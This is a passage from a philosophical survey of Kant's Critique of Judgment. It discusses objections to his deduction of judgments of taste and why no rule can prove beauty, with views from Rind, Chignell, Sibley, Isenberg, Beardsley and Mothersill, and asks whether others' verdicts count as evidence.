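Guyer and Ralf Meerbote, working independently around 1980, put the main objection to the argument as a dilemma. If free play occurs whenever someone perceives an object, people should find everything they perceive beautiful. If it does not always occur, then it requires something more than knowledge does, and the fact that people share what knowledge requires gives no reason to expect that they share free play.

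Rind traces the first half of the objection to Victor Basch, who noticed in 1896 that Kant's argument threatens to attach the pleasure of beauty to all knowledge. Rind explains that this would be absurd because, if free play is the condition that knowledge requires, a person could not read even a parking ticket without enjoying it. The conclusion that everything is beautiful might be tolerable on its own, since some philosophers have held it.

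To show that the difficulty does not depend on any particular account of free play, Rind states the argument with letters. Let *G* be whatever state of mind all knowledge requires, and let *S* be the more specific state that gives rise to the pleasure of beauty. The defender of Kant reasons:

- *G* is common to everyone.
- *S* is a kind of *G*.
- Therefore, *S* is common to everyone.

Rind compares this to arguing that migraine is common because headaches are common and migraine is a kind of headache. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "common" describes headaches as a whole, not each kind. If the inference did work, a similar one would show that knowledge requires *S* because it requires *G*, and the parking ticket example would apply again.

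If knowledge needs only some fit between imagination and understanding, while beauty needs a much closer one, then only some things would be beautiful. But this wouldn't justify demanding that everyone agree about them. Suppose two people recognise the same gate, so the fit is close enough for knowledge in both. In one person it is much closer, and she is delighted, while the other is indifferent. The argument doesn't show that the second person ought to have a closer fit, because he already has everything knowledge requires.

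Hud Hudson suggests a variation on this in which beauty and ugliness involve different "attunements" of the two capacities. He says all attunements are shareable, because otherwise knowledge would be impossible. Rind replies that this is true only of the attunements knowledge needs, and Hudson has to deny that knowledge needs the ones peculiar to beauty and ugliness.

The proposal also raises the question of how anyone can find a thing ugly. If ugliness came from a clash between imagination and understanding, and knowledge requires them to agree, nobody could perceive an ugly thing well enough to dislike it. Guyer concludes that Kant's theory does not allow a pure judgment of ugliness, while Kuplen argues in a dissertation that it does. Kant himself is inconsistent on this point, since he sometimes writes of judging by "liking or disliking" and mentions discord between the two capacities.

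Papp suspects that most of these troubles arise because Kant wanted his theory of taste both to explain judgments of beauty and to complete his theory of knowledge. For the second purpose, the state of mind behind a judgment of beauty should be present wherever people know anything, but an account of beauty has to explain why some things please and others do not.

### Allison: only a general right

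Allison thinks the objection expects too much of Kant. In his view, Kant wants to show only that demands for agreement about beauty can be legitimate in general. No philosophical argument could settle in advance whether I have a right to demand agreement about a particular rose. The footnote to §38 and the remark after it seem to support this reading, since in both Kant treats the right to demand agreement as unaffected by mistakes about particular cases.

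Chignell (2007), in *Kant on the normativity of taste*, finds this reading implausible. Just before §38, Kant repeatedly discusses claims about a particular flower, poem or building, and in §36 he states the problem as one about "the same object in every other individual". The argument can still be about particular judgments even though a person can never be certain of having judged purely.

The footnote does not answer the main objection either, because Kant is discussing people who *misjudge* the source of their pleasure. Suppose that two people look at a rose with no private interest and no concept of what it should be, and it sets off free play in only one of them. Neither has made that mistake, yet they disagree. Chignell calls this the particularity problem. Even if everyone can experience free play, different people might experience it with different objects.

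Allison's reading still shows that demanding agreement about a feeling need not be as foolish as demanding that everyone like Canary wine, provided the feeling comes from capacities that everyone has. But people who call a rose beautiful demand agreement about that rose, and the general right to demand agreement does not justify that particular demand.

### Ameriks: beauty is objective

Karl Ameriks argues that judgments of beauty are objective in the way judgments of colour are. A rose is red partly because of how it affects human eyes, yet "this rose is red" can be correct, and anyone who sees the rose in normal conditions ought to agree. If beauty is similar, it may be that only certain objects prompt free play and that everyone still has a reason to agree about them. Kant comes close to this view in §32, where he says we call a thing beautiful only for the quality by which it "adapts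 itself to our mode of taking it in".

The difficulty is that in the remark after §38, Kant denies that beauty is a concept of the object. Ginsborg objects that people can accept on someone else's word that a rose is red, but Kant insists that they must see a thing for themselves before judging it beautiful.

Ameriks's view would face another difficulty even if Kant had never denied it. Ameriks suggests that free play occurs whenever someone perceives a beautiful object *normally*. Rind asks what "normally" means. If it means "in such a way as to notice the beauty", the claim is empty. If it means "well enough to know what the object is", then everyone who recognises a rose would have to find it beautiful. With colour, we can identify normal viewers by asking them to tell samples apart, before asking what colour any rose is. Nobody has described a similar test for free play. Ameriks may be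 right about beauty, but without such a test, he has not shown that everyone ought to agree.

### Gracyk and Ginsborg: anything can be beautiful

Theodore Gracyk thinks Kant's view is that people can legitimately judge any object beautiful. Most commentators treat this result as disastrous, but Gracyk accepts it. Ginsborg makes the related point that if beauty is not a property of objects, no feature of an object could prevent a person from rightly finding it beautiful.

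This is less strange than it sounds, because saying that anyone could find a parking ticket beautiful doesn't imply that people must enjoy it to read it. Gracyk argues that things people call ugly are hard to take in as a unity, so they please less than other things. For Ginsborg, calling something ugly often means saying that it lacks the beauty one expected.

Kant's wording counts against their view, though. He opens §1 by asking how people distinguish whether something is beautiful or not, and in §48 he says that art can describe beautifully things that would be ugly in nature. Their view also changes the demand for agreement. Suppose one person finds a concrete wall beautiful and another feels nothing. If every object merits the pleasure, the second person has missed something, and would have missed something just the same if they felt nothing looking at a rose. The demand is then justified,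 but it doesn't distinguish the rose from the wall. If an object merely *may* please, the indifferent person has done nothing wrong, and there is no demand to justify.

### Rind and Kalar: the version in §21

Rind and Brent Kalar think Kant does better in §21 than in §38, because there he adds a premise that appears nowhere else in the book. He says that the proportion between imagination and understanding needed for knowledge *varies with the object*. In outline, Rind's reconstruction is:

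1. People can share their knowledge of an object.
2. Knowing any given object requires imagination and understanding to stand in a particular proportion, which depends on the object.
3. If people can share some knowledge, they can also share the state of mind it requires.
4. So, for each object, people can share the proportion needed to know it.
5. For some objects, this is the proportion in which the two capacities enliven each other most.
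6. So people can share that especially lively proportion when they perceive those objects.
7. The lively proportion necessarily gives rise to pleasure, so people can share the pleasure too.

This argument avoids the mistake about migraine because Kant now says that every proportion required for knowing an object is shareable, not just the general kind. The lively proportion is therefore shareable too, just as each migraine is unpleasant if each headache is. The argument also ties the pleasure to particular objects without making everything beautiful, because not every object calls for the lively proportion.

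However, a smaller version of the old problem returns. If knowing a rose requires the lively proportion, and this proportion always gives pleasure, then nobody could recognise a rose without enjoying its beauty, yet florists presumably do this often. We could say instead that anyone who perceives the rose normally will enjoy it, but this is Ameriks's suggestion again, and "normally" still needs an independent meaning.

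The new premise is also hard to believe. Kant gives no argument for it, and it seems to conflict with §39, where he says that taste requires the same proportion as ordinary sound understanding. Rind concludes that assuming judgments of beauty are legitimate would be less contentious than assuming the premise Kant needs to prove that they are.

He therefore suggests that Kant may have assumed that people have this right and wanted to show that his theory of the mind could explain it. Kant begins §38 with "If it is granted", and in Rind's translation he ends by saying that the pleasure "will allow of being rightfully expected of everyone". On this reading, the argument gives people who already accept the right some reason to accept the theory, at least until someone offers a better explanation. It gives people who doubt the right no reason to accept either the right or the theory.

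In 2008 Guyer proposed giving up Kant's claim to an *a priori* principle of taste and treating the theory as a contribution to the empirical psychology of taste. Free play would then be a psychological process, and only observation could show how often the same things set it off in different people. If they nearly always did, a person could confidently predict that others would agree about a rose, but would not yet have a right to demand that they agree.

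### Savile and Chignell: aesthetic ideas

Anthony Savile and Chignell both look for the missing premise in Kant's discussion of art. In §49, Kant uses "aesthetic idea" for a representation of the imagination that prompts more thought than any concept can capture. He connects aesthetic ideas with rational ideas, which are concepts of things that no experience could fully show, such as God, infinity or perfect virtue. He thinks reason leads everyone to form such concepts.

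On Savile's account, a successful work of art presents a rational idea in a concrete way unique to that work. Everyone has reason to care about the idea, so anyone can expect others to enjoy exploring it in that particular painting or poem. This addresses the particularity problem because the pleasure depends on something in the work.

Chignell objects that Savile has given up two of Kant's main claims. If the pleasure comes from satisfying a need to think about God or virtue, it is no longer disinterested. It would also depend on the work's subject matter, while Kant says it depends on how the person's imagination and understanding respond.

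Chignell's alternative uses what Kant calls aesthetic attributes. Kant's example is Jupiter's eagle with lightning in its claws. The eagle is not part of the concept of a creator god, but it suggests power and majesty, which suggest further thoughts. Someone who looks at a painting of the eagle and follows these thoughts senses that they belong together and that there will always be more. Chignell identifies this experience with free play. The pleasure comes from how the thoughts fit together, not from an interest in God, so it can remain disinterested. The painting prompts these thoughts, so he thinks one can expect it to do the same for others.

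This is the most promising attempt to explain why people should agree about the same object, although Chignell defends only a rational expectation that others will share the pleasure, not a stronger demand. Two difficulties remain. First, associations depend on what people have learned. A viewer who has never heard of Jupiter sees only a bird holding lightning. Chignell reasonably restricts his claim to people who are "properly situated", but he would need to explain what this requires without making it mean "able to enjoy the painting". Second, the account suits paintings and poems better than a rose or the scrollwork on a gate. Kant says that natural beauty also involves aesthetic ideas, and Chignell suggests that it hints at nature as one complete, ordered system. It is not obvious why a rose would hint at this more than a thistle does.

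In *Ogilby, Milton, Canary Wine, and the Red Scorpion*, Chignell raises a further problem for his own view. David Hume thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a seventeenth-century mapmaker who wrote bad verse, with John Milton. But Ogilby's poems also deal with virtue and other large themes, and a reader with a lively imagination can find associations in almost anything. If such associations are enough to make a poem beautiful, Ogilby's poems are beautiful too. Chignell replies that a beautiful work must present its idea in a particularly effective way, and he allows that beauty may come in degrees and that Ogilby's poems might have a little of it.

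He admits that he cannot say in general what makes the way effective, and he thinks he shouldn't be able to, because a formula for it would amount to the science of beauty that Kant considered impossible. His account therefore describes what a correct judgment of beauty would be like, but it can't be used to decide which of two readers who disagree about a poem is right.

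## Why no rule can prove that something is beautiful

In §44 Kant rules out a science of beauty. Such a science would have to prove whether a thing is beautiful, and someone who relied on a proof would not be making a judgment of beauty. Kant argues for this mainly in §33 and §34, starting with two examples.

### The poem and the dish

Kant imagines that a man reads me his poem and I dislike it. To prove that it is beautiful, the man cites Charles Batteux and Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, two famous eighteenth-century critics. Batteux had tried to derive all the fine arts from one principle, the imitation of beautiful nature. Lessing held that poetry should narrate actions, which follow one another in time, and leave the depiction of objects to painting. Kant says that even if the passages I like least obey the critics' rules perfectly, I will refuse to listen. I would rather believe that the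 rules are false, or don't apply to this poem, than let them determine my judgment.

In the second example, someone lists the ingredients of a dish, points out that I like every one of them, and correctly adds that the dish is wholesome. I still want to taste it myself. Kant thinks this is one of the main reasons people call the ability to judge beauty "taste".

The poet appeals to rules that other people laid down, so I could reply that their taste differs from mine. I can't say this about the dish, because the list contains only things I like. The list still fails as a proof, because I may like herring and chocolate separately but not together. A defender of rules could answer that the list should have included the proportions and how the ingredients affect each other. But even with a complete recipe, I would not have tasted the dish. Whether this matters depends on what the proof was meant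 to achieve.

### The missing syllogism

In §34 Kant says what a principle of taste would have to be. It would be a general premise that lets us infer that an object is beautiful from the concept it falls under. For the poem, the inference would be:

- Every poem with features *F* is beautiful.
- This poem has features *F*.
- Therefore, this poem is beautiful.

Kant calls such a principle "absolutely impossible", because I must feel the pleasure directly in perceiving the thing, and nobody can talk me into it with proofs. His argument seems to be:

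1. To judge a thing beautiful is to judge it on the basis of one's own pleasure in perceiving it.
2. Accepting the premises of a proof does not give anyone this pleasure.
3. So nobody can reach a judgment of beauty just by accepting the premises of a proof.
4. So no true general premise connects the features of things with their beauty.

The first premise follows from what Kant means by a judgment of beauty. The second also seems right. If someone proves that a sonnet contains a hidden acrostic, I may enjoy the sonnet more, but the pleasure comes from rereading it. The third step follows from these two, but the fourth does not. An argument can't give me a toothache, but a dentist may know a true generalisation about which teeth hurt. Similarly, it could be true that everyone ought to take pleasure in any poem with features *F*, even though each reader would have to read the poem to feel the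 pleasure.

In §35, Kant also argues that if a thing were beautiful because it fell under a concept, proofs could force everyone to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a related distinction from the book's introduction. In "determining" judgment, a person already has a concept and brings a particular thing under it, while in "reflecting" judgment, the person has only the particular thing and looks for something universal to bring it under. Judgments of beauty are reflecting, so the person making one does not start with the general premise that a proof would need.

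This shows that a poem's beauty does not *consist in* its having features *F*, but it leaves open whether all poems with these features are beautiful. Suppose that, after centuries of comparison, every known poem with features *F* had pleased every attentive reader. The generalisation that all such poems are beautiful might well be true, like "All tulips are beautiful". But if I read the next such poem attentively and disliked it, no one could use the generalisation to prove me wrong, because my response would be evidence against it.

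Even so, the listener in §33 may be too quick to cover his ears. A physicist whose measurement conflicts with a well-tested law first checks the instrument. Similarly, a reader who dislikes a poem that satisfies well-tested rules has some reason to read it again, since he may have been tired or annoyed with the poet. But he still has to judge the poem by reading it rather than by applying the rules.

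Kant also considers regularity as a candidate for *F*, since critics often gave circles, squares and cubes as the simplest examples of beauty. In the remark after §22, he replies that preferring a circle to a scrawl takes only ordinary understanding, not taste, because regular figures are easy to grasp and useful for many purposes. He then discusses William Marsden's description of Sumatra. Marsden reported that the island's wild beauty no longer attracted him because it was everywhere, but that he was delighted to find a pepper garden in the forest, with its stakes in parallel rows. Kant thinks that if Marsden had spent a day in the garden, its order would soon have bored him, whereas nature's variety would have kept his imagination busy.

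### Grounds and predictors

Kant's remark about the pepper garden is a general claim about taste, that people soon tire of strict regularity. Anyone could test it by spending a day there. Kant allows for such claims in §34, where he says that criticism, when it is an art, tries to apply to works the psychological rules that taste in fact follows. He denies only that these rules can decide whether a work is beautiful.

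A *ground* is what a verdict is based on and what would justify it. A *predictor* is a feature that lets someone forecast the verdict, whether or not the verdict is based on it. Suppose a museum's floor is worn in front of the paintings that most visitors call beautiful. A guard could use the worn patches to predict which paintings the next visitor will call beautiful, but no visitor calls a painting beautiful because of the floor.

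A feature can influence a judgment of beauty without justifying it. Visitors may like a painting better because of its gilt frame, but they would not give the frame as a reason for calling the painting beautiful. Kant says in §14 that a gilt frame that only recommends a painting by its charm is finery, and that it harms genuine beauty.

For Kant, a judgment of beauty is based on the pleasure a person takes in perceiving the thing, provided that the pleasure comes from free play. The curves in a painting matter because a viewer takes pleasure in seeing them. If I have not seen the painting and someone tells me about its curves, I can use that information only to predict whether I will like it. Even an accurate prediction would not be a judgment of beauty, because someone could correctly predict every visitor's verdict without ever having found a painting beautiful.

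Rules might still predict people's judgments of beauty well, even if they cannot be the basis for those judgments. People might agree so closely about paintings that a short list of features would predict nearly every verdict, or their verdicts might seem almost random. Kant's argument is compatible with both possibilities, and only measurement can show which is closer to the truth.

### The antinomy of taste

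Kant returns to the question of proof in §56 and §57, where he presents what he calls an antinomy, a pair of claims that contradict each other although both seem well supported. He begins with two common sayings. "Everyone has his own taste" means that a verdict rests on private feeling, so others need not agree. "There is no disputing about taste" means that a verdict might be valid for everyone, but no one could prove it.

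Between these two sayings Kant places a third idea, that people can *contend* about taste. To dispute, in his sense, is to try to settle a disagreement by proofs from definite concepts. To contend is to try to reach agreement when no such proofs are available. Two friends who argue about a slow movement on their way home from a concert are contending. They must have some hope of agreeing, which they could not have if each verdict rested only on private feeling. This leads to the antinomy:

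- **Thesis:** A judgment of beauty does not rest on concepts, because otherwise people could dispute about it and settle the matter by proofs.
- **Antithesis:** A judgment of beauty does rest on concepts, because otherwise people could not even contend about it, or claim that others ought to agree.

Kant's solution is that "concept" means something different in each claim. According to the thesis, the judgment does not rest on a *determinate* concept, such as "square", which we can apply to what we perceive. According to the antithesis, it rests on an *indeterminate* concept, that of the supersensible, which is the imperceptible basis of both ourselves and the objects we perceive. The judgment can claim to hold for everyone because it refers to this common basis, but nobody can prove it because we cannot use the concept to learn anything about an object.

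The two claims no longer contradict each other, but it is doubtful that the supersensible explains anything. In *Kant and the Claims of Taste* (1979), Guyer argued that Kant did not need it, because Kant had already based the claim to everyone's agreement on free play. If that argument works, people can contend about beauty without relying on any concept, so the antithesis is false.

If the argument fails, the supersensible doesn't seem to help. It underlies a dull wall as much as a rose, so it gives no reason why people should agree that the rose in particular is beautiful. In §57 Kant asserts, more than argues, that the claim to everyone's agreement would not hold without it. He also describes the indeterminate concept more modestly, as the concept of a general ground for nature's suiting our power of judgment. This is closer to free play, but then the solution adds little to what he had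 already argued.

The distinction between disputing and contending is useful even without Kant's appeal to the supersensible. People do argue about beauty, and they sometimes change each other's minds. If they are not giving proofs, we need another account of what they are doing.

### What critics may do

Kant agrees with Hume that critics can reason more plausibly than cooks, but says that critics, like cooks, must still rely on their own pleasure or displeasure. They cannot put the ground of their verdicts into a general formula. But they can correct and widen other people's judgments by analysing examples to show how a particular work suits the interplay of imagination and understanding. Kant calls this "criticism as an art". He distinguishes it from criticism as a science, which investigates the capacity to judge and is what he is doing in the book.

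Kant gives a similar account of how artists learn from each other. In §47 he says that anyone can learn what Newton discovered, because Newton could make every step plain. Homer could not have shown how his ideas came together, since he did not know himself. Other poets therefore have to gather the rule of a poem from the poem itself, since the rule is not a formula. They should use the poem to test their own talent and not simply copy it. In §60 Kant adds that a teacher must show a pupil what to do and how, and that general rules serve mainly as reminders.

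Still, Kant thinks every fine art has a mechanical part that follows rules. In poetry, this part includes correct language and metre (§43). A critic can therefore prove that a line has one foot too many, but not that the line would be more beautiful without it.

Adherent beauty allows more rules than free beauty, because people judge a church or a palace partly by what it is supposed to be. One such rule might be that a church should not have the ornaments of a ballroom. In §16 Kant accepts rules for certain objects with a purpose, but he considers them rules for combining the beautiful with the good, not rules of taste. An architect can use the rule about churches to decide where an ornament is out of place, but not whether the ornament is beautiful. In §48 Kant extends the point to works of art in general.

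A rule can also give a necessary condition for beauty without giving a sufficient one. In §17 Kant describes the "normal idea" of a species, an average figure that he suggests the mind forms by something like laying the images of a thousand men on top of one another. A figure that violates this standard cannot be beautiful of its kind, but meeting the standard only makes a figure correct, not necessarily beautiful. Kant's example is the *Doryphorus*, a statue by the Greek sculptor Polycletus that was famous as a model of proportion.

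### Isenberg on what a critic's remark is for

The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg gave a fuller account of criticism without proofs in his 1949 article "Critical Communication". He argued against the view that a critic's reasoning has three parts: a verdict, such as "this painting is good"; a reason, such as "the outline of its figures rises and falls like a wave"; and a general norm that connects the two, such as "wave-like outlines make paintings better".

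Isenberg took the remark about the wave from a critic's description of El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. The remark helps people appreciate the painting, but hardly anyone believes the norm, since many bad pictures contain wavy outlines. Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, quotes Isenberg's claim that no "purely descriptive statement" in all of criticism would make us say in advance that we will like a work better if the statement is true. Sibley finds this highly questionable as a claim about what people like. He seems right, since someone who loves ships may well expect to like a painting more if told that it shows one. But this is a fact about that person's preferences and not a norm for judging paintings.

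Isenberg thought that the critic's remark directs perception. The words "rises and falls like a wave" fit countless outlines, but someone standing in front of the painting can use them to find the one the critic means. If the remark succeeds, the viewer sees what the critic sees. The two may or may not then agree about the painting's value.

This is close to Kant's view that critics should analyse examples, and it explains how the two friends after the concert could contend without proofs. One points out that the cello's last phrase repeats the opening, and the other listens for it next time. But a spotlight could also make a viewer notice the outline in El Greco's painting, and nobody would call the spotlight a reason. If a remark only causes people to notice something, it is unclear how it *supports* the verdict. Isenberg could reply that the remark, unlike the spotlight, identifies what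 viewers are responding to. This makes the verdict easier to understand, but it doesn't show that anyone who sees the outline and remains unmoved is wrong.

*Beardsley ve Isenberg’in Eleştirel Kuramlarında Estetik Yargıların Savunulabilirliği Üzerine*, which compares Isenberg with his opponent Monroe Beardsley, takes a more favourable view and concludes that Isenberg gives equal weight to feeling and to the validity of the verdict. *Rethinking Critical Communication* (2010) connects the issue with the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy's work and with a dispute between generalists and particularists. Generalists think that a feature that is a reason in one case must also count in others. Particularists such as Dancy hold that the same feature can count for one thing and against another.

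### Sibley on why descriptions are never enough

The British philosopher Frank Sibley divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can tell that a painting has pale colours, or that a novel has many characters. It takes taste to tell that the painting is serene, or that the characters never come to life. Sibley calls words that take taste to apply "aesthetic terms", such as "beautiful", "delicate", "graceful", "balanced" and "garish". He uses "taste" to mean an ability to notice things, not a liking for them, so his argument does not depend on Kant's theory of pleasure.

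Sibley accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase may be delicate *because* of its pale colour and its curves. But he denies that any set of ordinary features could guarantee that a vase is delicate. To show how unusual this is, he compares aesthetic terms with other kinds of words:

| Word | How ordinary features settle whether it applies |
|---|---|
| "Square" | Four equal sides and four right angles are both necessary and sufficient. |
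| "Intelligent" | No single feature is necessary, but enough features from an open list are sufficient. Being good at chess can count only in favour. |
| "Contract" | Offer and acceptance are sufficient unless something such as fraud or duress defeats them. |
| "Delicate" | No set of features is sufficient, even if nothing seems to count against it. |

Paleness, slimness and lightness are typical of delicate things, but also of insipid or washed-out ones, so a vase could have all three and be merely insipid. Sibley remarks that a failed painting in the manner of Degas may look more like a successful one than either looks like a good Fragonard. Regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Sibley thinks a more precise vocabulary would not help, since exactly the same shade of colour may make one picture succeed and another fail.

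The point about colour shows that no single shade guarantees delicacy. A complete description of an object still might, because an exact duplicate of a delicate vase would presumably be delicate too. But a rule that covered only exact duplicates couldn't help anyone judge a different vase.

Sibley allows that rules can sometimes show that an aesthetic term does not apply. If a painting in the next room consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn background, we can know without looking that it is not garish. *Aesthetic Appraisal* agrees with his main thesis but argues that calling such conditions "negative" invites a mistaken objection. No one can use these conditions to prove that a painting is serene.

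One of Sibley's footnotes contains a more awkward case for his thesis. He imagines a face with one rheumy red eye, the other eye missing, a warty nose and greenish skin. He admits that this description might be enough to justify calling the face ugly, though he considers such cases rare. When a description makes us say that something "must be" beautiful, he thinks we usually mean only that it very probably is. Perhaps ugliness is easier to establish because a few serious defects can ruin a face, whereas a face with several merits may still be spoiled by something else.

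Other philosophers have questioned whether aesthetic terms are so free of rules. Ted Cohen argued in 1973 that Sibley's division between aesthetic and non-aesthetic terms does not hold, since nearly anyone can see that certain lines are graceful. This makes the boundary less clear, but it does not supply a rule for recognising graceful lines from a description. Kai-Uwe Hoffmann finds many rules in Sibley's own account of terms that both describe and evaluate. For instance, a speaker must not rely on someone else's testimony to use such a term correctly. But a speaker who follows this rule must still look at each vase to decide whether it is elegant.

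Sibley also illustrates the difference between a ground and a predictor with a man who lacks taste and wants to hide it. By careful observation the man works out some generalisations about delicate things, and he often says what a person with taste would say. But he only guesses that a vase is delicate, without seeing that it is. If someone falsely told him that another vase was delicate and gave a plausible explanation, he would not notice the deception. He would have no more reason to choose beautiful things for himself than a deaf man would have to avoid noisy places.

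Sibley adds that the man could have no great confidence in his guesses, because a slight change in an object might upset his calculations. Analysing the word "delicate" can't establish this, because it is a claim about how well his generalisations predict. Sibley doesn't need the claim, because even if the man improved his generalisations until he never made a mistake, he would still not have seen that anything was delicate.

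If descriptions cannot prove that a painting is graceful or dynamic, critics have to help others see it in some other way. Sibley lists seven methods:

1. They point out ordinary features, such as the tiny figure of Icarus in Bruegel's painting.
2. They name the quality itself, saying, for example, that a drawing is nervous and delicate.
3. They link the two, asking whether certain lines and points of colour don't give the picture vitality.
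4. They use similes and metaphors.
5. They make comparisons, or ask how the picture would look if one colour were lighter.
6. They repeat themselves and try words with similar meanings.
7. They use gestures and tones of voice.

Parents and teachers use the same methods when they teach children to call music jolly or sad. Sibley thinks we need no further explanation of why the methods work, just as we need none when we take a book into good light and a companion sees that it is red. But people with normal eyesight nearly always agree about the book. When a critic's methods fail, Sibley says, the critic may conclude that the listener lacks sensitivity or that he himself does, but the methods don't show which of them lacks it.

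### Beardsley's case for general criteria

Monroe Beardsley defended general standards of criticism in his 1958 book *Aesthetics*, which *On the Historical Significance and Structure of Monroe Beardsley's Aesthetics* calls a watershed in analytic philosophy of art. He argued that a critic's reasons must be general. If jokes improve one play and spoil another, the critic should be able to explain the difference by naming a quality that would be a merit in either. The drunken porter's jokes in *Macbeth*, for example, may make the murder scenes around them more intense, while similar jokes in another tragedy might only break the mood.

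Beardsley proposed three basic merits: unity, complexity and intensity. In his view, an increase in any of them always makes a work better, as long as the other two do not decrease. He thought other features, such as jokes, matter because of their effect on these three. The dissertation *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* (1989) explains that this view relies on a theory that art is valuable because it can cause aesthetic experience. The dissertation accepts the theory but argues that other features can also cause such experience.

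Beardsley and Sibley disagree less than they seem to. Sibley counts "unified" as an aesthetic term, and his main thesis is that ordinary features, such as the number of themes in a sonata, cannot guarantee that such a term applies. Beardsley claims that if a sonata is unified, this counts in its favour. Sibley says that he would also reject general criteria of merit, but he treats this as a separate question. A person could consistently accept both his main thesis and Beardsley's criteria. They would still need taste to hear whether the sonata is unified before they could apply the criteria, so the criteria would not give Kant's poet the proof he wanted.

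It is also hard to find a case that would count against Beardsley's criteria. If critics praise a novel for being disorderly, he can say that the disorder made it more complex or more intense. He may be right, but we can't test this unless we can measure unity and intensity separately from the novel's merit. The criteria also give us no way to weigh a more unified poem against a more intense one. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* argues that aesthetic qualities are not comparable even between very similar works, and concludes that people have no rational basis for ranking works. That conclusion is too strong, because some comparisons don't require weighing one quality against another. If two drafts of a poem differ only in that one contains a clumsy line, we can prefer the other for that reason.

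Beardsley's criteria resemble the psychological rules that Kant allows in §34, since both are generalizations about what tends to produce a certain kind of experience. Beardsley thinks a work's value *is* its capacity to produce that experience, so evidence about what produces it can justify a verdict. I could conclude from other listeners' responses that a sonata has this capacity even if it bores me. But I could not call it beautiful in Kant's sense, because that verdict has to rest on my own pleasure.

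### Mothersill: true verdicts without laws

In *Beauty Restored*, Mothersill (1984) agrees with Kant that there are no laws of taste, but she holds that some judgments of taste are true and that people can show this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Aesthetic Judgment*, part of what she means by calling them genuine judgments is that people who make them aim to be correct.

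Mothersill defines a thing as beautiful if it is the kind of thing that causes pleasure because of its aesthetic properties. She uses "aesthetic properties" more narrowly than Sibley might. Two things share such a property only if nobody could tell them apart by perceiving them. The aesthetic properties of a sonata performance therefore depend on exactly how it sounds. This explains why there are no useful laws of taste. "Whatever sounds exactly like this is beautiful" may be true, but it applies only to this performance and its duplicates.

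Mothersill is puzzled by how such judgments can be true when there are no laws of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to be gripped by this puzzle, and truth without laws does seem common. People can find out that "This tea is sweet" is true by tasting the tea, without a law about which teas are sweet. The harder question for her definition is *whose* pleasure counts. If a sonata is beautiful because it would please most listeners, evidence about listeners could show that it is beautiful, but that evidence alone would not show that the rest ought to enjoy it.

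## Whether other people's verdicts can count as evidence

Kant thinks that other people's verdicts may give you good reason to doubt your judgment of beauty, but that no number of them can correct it. Suppose you remember a film as being in colour, and forty friends tell you it was in black and white. You would conclude that your memory was wrong. If you found the film dull and the same friends, whose taste you trust, told you it was beautiful, Kant thinks you could not conclude from their agreement alone that you were wrong.

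### The autonomy of taste

In §31 Kant says that the universal validity of a judgment of beauty depends on the autonomy of the person judging, who has to go by their own pleasure. It does not come from a "collection of votes", or from asking other people what they feel. Someone who calls a film beautiful claims that everyone ought to enjoy it. A vote could not establish this, because it would show only how many people had enjoyed the film.

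Kant's example in §32 is a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful. Neither the public nor his friends can talk him out of it. He may change the poem to please them because he wants recognition, but he still thinks they have bad taste. He gives up his earlier opinion only later, of his own accord, when practice has sharpened his judgment.

The friends may have been right about the poem from the start, but Kant thinks the poet still should not have based his verdict on theirs. That would have been heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, in which something outside a person determines their judgment. Autonomy doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right, since the poet judged autonomously both when he admired his poem and when he stopped admiring it.

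### A hundred voices

In §33 Kant imagines a man who does not find a building, view or poem beautiful, although a hundred people praise it. The man may pretend to like it so that people will not think he lacks taste. He may even begin to wonder whether he has seen enough things of that kind to have formed his taste properly. Kant compares him to someone who thinks he sees a wood in the distance and starts to doubt his own eyes when everyone else sees a town.

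Kant says that if many people have seen the same thing, their reports can be adequate proof of a fact, even for someone who believes he saw something else. But other people's pleasure can never be the ground of his own judgment of beauty. Their disagreement may rightly make him doubt his verdict, but it cannot convince him that the verdict is wrong.

A little arithmetic shows why this is odd. Suppose you are fairly sure that you saw a wood, so that the odds of its being a town are only 1 to 9. Suppose also that other observers judge independently and that each is right six times out of ten. Every report of a town then multiplies the odds by 6/4, or 1.5:

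odds of a town after *n* reports = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

After three reports of a town, you should be less confident that it is a wood, though a wood is still more likely. After six, a town is more likely, and after forty the odds are more than a million to one in favor of a town. Kant accepts that, with woods and towns, a few reports can make you doubt and enough further reports of the same kind can convince you. With beauty, he accepts the doubt but denies that more reports could ever convince you. Robson and Sinclair treat this as a puzzle about two claims, which they call "Autonomy" and "Doubt".

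Kant's theory suggests an explanation for the difference, though he does not give one in §33. A judgment of beauty goes wrong when something private affects the person's response. If forty friends enjoyed the film and you did not, perhaps you were tired, or you dislike the lead actor. That would be a reason to withdraw your verdict, but it would not let you adopt theirs, because to judge the film beautiful you would have to take pleasure in it yourself rather than rely on theirs. By contrast, you can believe there is a town on the hill because other people believe it.

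### Classics and other standpoints

Kant considers an objection to the autonomy of taste. People recommend ancient works as models and call their authors classical, which suggests that taste comes from earlier generations. He replies in §32 that people also treat the ancient mathematicians as models of rigour, and nobody concludes that mathematical reasoning is mere imitation. He adds that anyone who had to start from nothing would make mistakes, in mathematics as much as in poetry. He also thinks that in religion a story about a virtuous person has more effect than any general precept, but those who hear it still have to find the source of virtue in themselves.

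Kant therefore distinguishes following a work from imitating it. A poet who follows Homer goes to the same sources Homer used and learns from him only how to use them, rather than copying his battle scenes. Kant says taste needs examples more than any other ability, because concepts and precepts cannot determine its judgments. The best examples are the works people have esteemed longest.

This gives other people's verdicts a larger role than §31 suggests, since centuries of esteem are a kind of collection of votes. These verdicts help to decide which poems a beginner reads, though not what the beginner should think of them. But the comparison with mathematics has a weakness, because a student of Euclid can check every step of a proof, while someone who comes to love Homer after years of reading him cannot check in the same way whether their taste has improved or they have merely got used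 to him.

Other people's judgments can also play a part in our own when we only imagine them. In §40 Kant lists three maxims: to think for oneself, to think from the standpoint of everyone else, and to think consistently. He connects the second with enlarged thought, in which a person sets aside the limits of their own standpoint by considering others' *possible* judgments more than their actual ones.

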